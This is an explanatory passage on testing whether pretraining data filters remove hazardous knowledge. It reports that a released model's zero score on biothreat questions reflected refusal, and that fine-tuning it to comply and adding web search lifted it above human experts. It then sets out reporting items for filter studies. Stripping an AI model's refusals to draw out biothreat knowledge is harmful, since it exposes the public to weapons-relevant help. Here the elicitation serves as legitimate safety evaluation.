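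The same study shows that an ordinary test of a finished model can be very misleading. On one set of written questions about biological threats, the released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer. After OpenAI's researchers trained it to comply and to search the web for biological information, it scored above human experts. The zero was therefore not evidence that the model lacked this knowledge or that the data filter had removed it.

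Training a second full-sized model for a test clearly costs too much for the largest models, but a company could afford a smaller pair. OpenAI reports that training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 processors. Tice and colleagues needed about 20,000 such hours for each of their models, so a pair of that size would have added about 2% to the computation. Anthropic's experiment with weapons filters shows that a company can publish such a test.

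### Judging a published result

Companies sometimes have good reasons to withhold details. A blocklist of dangerous biological terms, for example, could help someone look for the information it was meant to remove. But a developer can publish most of what a reader needs without revealing anything hazardous. The most useful item to publish is the number of flagged samples and the total number of samples for each model, on each group of prompts. Readers can use these counts to calculate the size of the effect and the sampling uncertainty, which they can't do from a phrase such as "80% less harmful content". The other items in the table help readers judge whether the filter caused the difference and whether the difference is likely to hold for the product.

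| Item | What the developer should report |
|---|---|
| Removed data | How it defined the unwanted content, which filter and threshold it used, what share of examples and tokens the filter removed, and estimates of its precision and recall |
| Quantity | How much data each model processed, how much of it was distinct, and whether repeats or replacements filled the gap |
| Seeds | How many complete training runs it made on each dataset and the result of each, with repeats of fine-tuning or sampling listed separately |
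| Prompts | Where each group of prompts came from, when it chose them, how many there were, and the sampling settings |
| Judges | Who or what scored the samples, how often they erred on each model's outputs, and whether they shared data or definitions with the filter |
| Counts | Flagged samples and totals for both models, for each group of prompts |
| Retained capabilities | Separate scores for the subjects closest to the removed one and for the groups of people the filter may affect, as well as overall averages |
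| Elicitation | What it tried in order to bring out the removed content, such as repeated sampling, examples in the prompt, web search or fine-tuning, and how much of it each model needed |
| Distance to the product | How the pair and the released model differ in size, data, post-training and tools, and which tests it repeated on the released model |
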